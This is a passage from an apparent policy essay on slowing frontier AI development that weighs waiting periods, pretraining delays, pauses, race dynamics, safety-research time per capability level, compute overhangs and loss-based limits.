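These are mostly median results from very wide ranges. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, which a real law might not do. Since both analyses use the same forecasting model, their agreement is weak evidence that the forecasting model is right.

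Gould and Bostock point out that four months is far less than the one or two years Amodei hopes for. The waiting period is only one of his proposals, and he would let an agency extend it. Patel's stricter version, which starts counting at public release, would slow research further. Still, 60 days is clearly too short to gain a year in this model.

The delay to pretraining has an even smaller effect. Lifland estimates that pausing pretraining for six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the pause, so the delayed run starts with better methods and makes up most of the lost time.

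Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things, since a company can lose customers during the six weeks it lacks a newer model even if it later reaches dangerous capabilities almost on schedule. The extra security alone could justify the delay if it prevents the theft of the next model's weights.

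### A longer slowdown, and the argument for speed

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks Amodei underestimates the problem. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is much longer than the American lead over China, so such a slowdown would probably require an agreement between the two countries.

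He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would miss its benefits. He also thinks companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

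The disagreement is partly about politics but mainly about how much time alignment needs. If it needs one extra year, a country with a lead of several months might get most of the way alone, particularly if export controls slowed its rival. No likely lead would be enough if alignment needs ten extra years. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that domestic rules may be a sensible place to begin, although the group's preferred plan starts with an international agreement.

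David Sacks would reject both courses. He warned in June that restrictions on access to models could make America lose the AI race, but his argument is stronger against limits on training. A training limit delays the next model itself, while under a release limit a company can still use its best model for research and its government can use it too.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the logic of such a race before arguing against it. AGI means AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. Suppose two countries can each race to build it or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 units of benefit, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back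 than if both raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing increases several dangers, including loss of control, misuse and nuclear war, so they lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race. But the dilemma remains, because a country that expects its rival to race still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

They therefore need further arguments. They doubt that a small lead would let anyone dominate the world, because a rival falling behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. The simple table of payoffs also leaves out how one country's actions affect whether the other races at all. Sacks's view is more convincing if China will push ahead whether or not America holds back or offers an agreement.

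### How long each model is available for study

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give the clearest argument that safety research needs slower development. They use a framework from Carlsmith (2025), in which the capability frontier is the level of capability a developer has reached and the safety range is the highest level it can handle safely. Danger begins when the frontier passes the safety range. Tests can show that this is about to happen, but a developer can act on the warning only if it is able to hold back.

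Now suppose racing doubles the speed of development. Developers replace each model twice as quickly, so researchers have half as long to study AI at that level. If safety research at capability level c produces s(c) units of progress a year and capability rises at v levels a year, a small step dc gives

s(c) × dc / v

units of safety progress. Doubling v halves this at every level, so less safety progress has built up by the time any dangerous level arrives.

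Supporters of faster development reply that safety research depends on frontier models. Researchers learn more by studying a model that can deceive people than one that can't, and powerful models can do some of the research themselves. In terms of the formula, s(c) rises with c. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true, but it doesn't refute the halving argument, because faster development brings the more informative models sooner and also replaces them at the frontier sooner.

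When to slow down depends partly on how much more research produces with advanced models than with weak ones. If a year of research on an advanced model produces four times as much as a year on a weak one, a year of delay is worth four times as much late in AI development as early on. This supports Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little.

The halving argument holds only if the amount of safety research per year doesn't grow as fast as development speeds up. If a race doubled both the rate of progress and the number of safety researchers, the total safety research done at each level of capability would stay the same. AI could do the same by speeding up safety research as much as capability research. That is the hopeful case for fast progress, but METR's finding that models couldn't design a useful evaluation counts against it for now. A race could equally well pull staff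 and computing power away from safety.

Danger must also depend more on how capable AI is than on the date. If the main worry were a rival country's project with its own timetable, slowing the more careful developer would give its researchers more time with each of its own models but leave them no better prepared for the rival's. Many responses to AI also depend on legislatures, courts and international negotiations, which better models can't speed up much, so these responses need slower AI progress even if AI speeds up safety research.

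Release limits and fast development each make the other more harmful to outside researchers. Suppose a model stays at the frontier for 12 months and outsiders get access after three. They have nine months to study it while it is still the best. If development doubles in speed, the model stays at the frontier for only six months, and the same delay leaves outsiders with three. Their time falls by two-thirds, while the developer's own researchers lose half of theirs.

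### What builds up during a pause

The main objection to pauses is that they may create an overhang. During a pause, companies may keep buying chips and discovering better methods. When the pause ends, they can use all of these at once, and capability jumps.

In its simplest form, the argument is that after a pause, AI suddenly catches up to where it would have been without one, but no further, and researchers lose the chance to study the levels in between. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Without a pause, each level lasts six months. A one-year pause begins just before level 2.

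| | No pause | Pause with a full overhang | Pause with no overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months at level 1 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Months at level 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Months at level 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| When level 4 arrives | Month 18 | Month 18 | Month 30 |

With a full overhang, the pause trades a year at levels 2 and 3 for an extra year at level 1. This is a bad trade if researchers would have learned more from the more advanced models, or if society adapts better to small steps. With no overhang, researchers gain a year. Real cases will be somewhere in between, because a company still needs months to train a large model after a pause.

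How much accumulates depends on what the pause covers. Anthropic's delay covers pretraining but not research, so Lifland expects it to gain only days. He prefers a limit on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which would also slow the discovery of new methods. But chips would still pile up unless the limit also covered the factories or the buyers.

The effect of restrictions also depends on whether researchers can find better methods without ever-larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, explains that some methods may show their value only at a new scale. If much progress comes from such methods, a training pause would stop that progress, and few new methods would accumulate in the meantime. He notes that METR found no coming bottleneck, which counts against this, but he still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow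 progress later.

OpenAI may have accidentally provided an example of an overhang. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum user attributes the sudden fall in the company's pretraining loss to delayed scaling. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of research and its accumulated chips in quick succession. If so, the overhang caused the sharp acceleration, and AI's help with research may have had little to do with it.

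The timing fits gw's account well, but the size of the speed-up is harder to explain. Two years of progress at the earlier rate would lower the loss by only 0.044, which OpenAI gained in under four months at the new rate. gw's account can explain a longer run of fast progress only if the same failure to scale up had made the earlier rate unusually low. That is possible, but a line fitted through the whole of 2022 to 2025 can't confirm it. Future figures will help, because progress from an overhang will slow once the overhang is used up, whereas a speed-up from AI building AI could continue.

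A company can also limit the jump by coming out of a pause in steps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each company commit to a series of limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after its ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. A company could then use stored chips and methods to reach the next limit quickly, but not to skip it.

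Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, examines this idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and responds by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but it measures a model before reinforcement learning adds skills such as programming. A company could therefore comply with a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable, so the other measurements in Pachocki's proposal would have to detect those gains.
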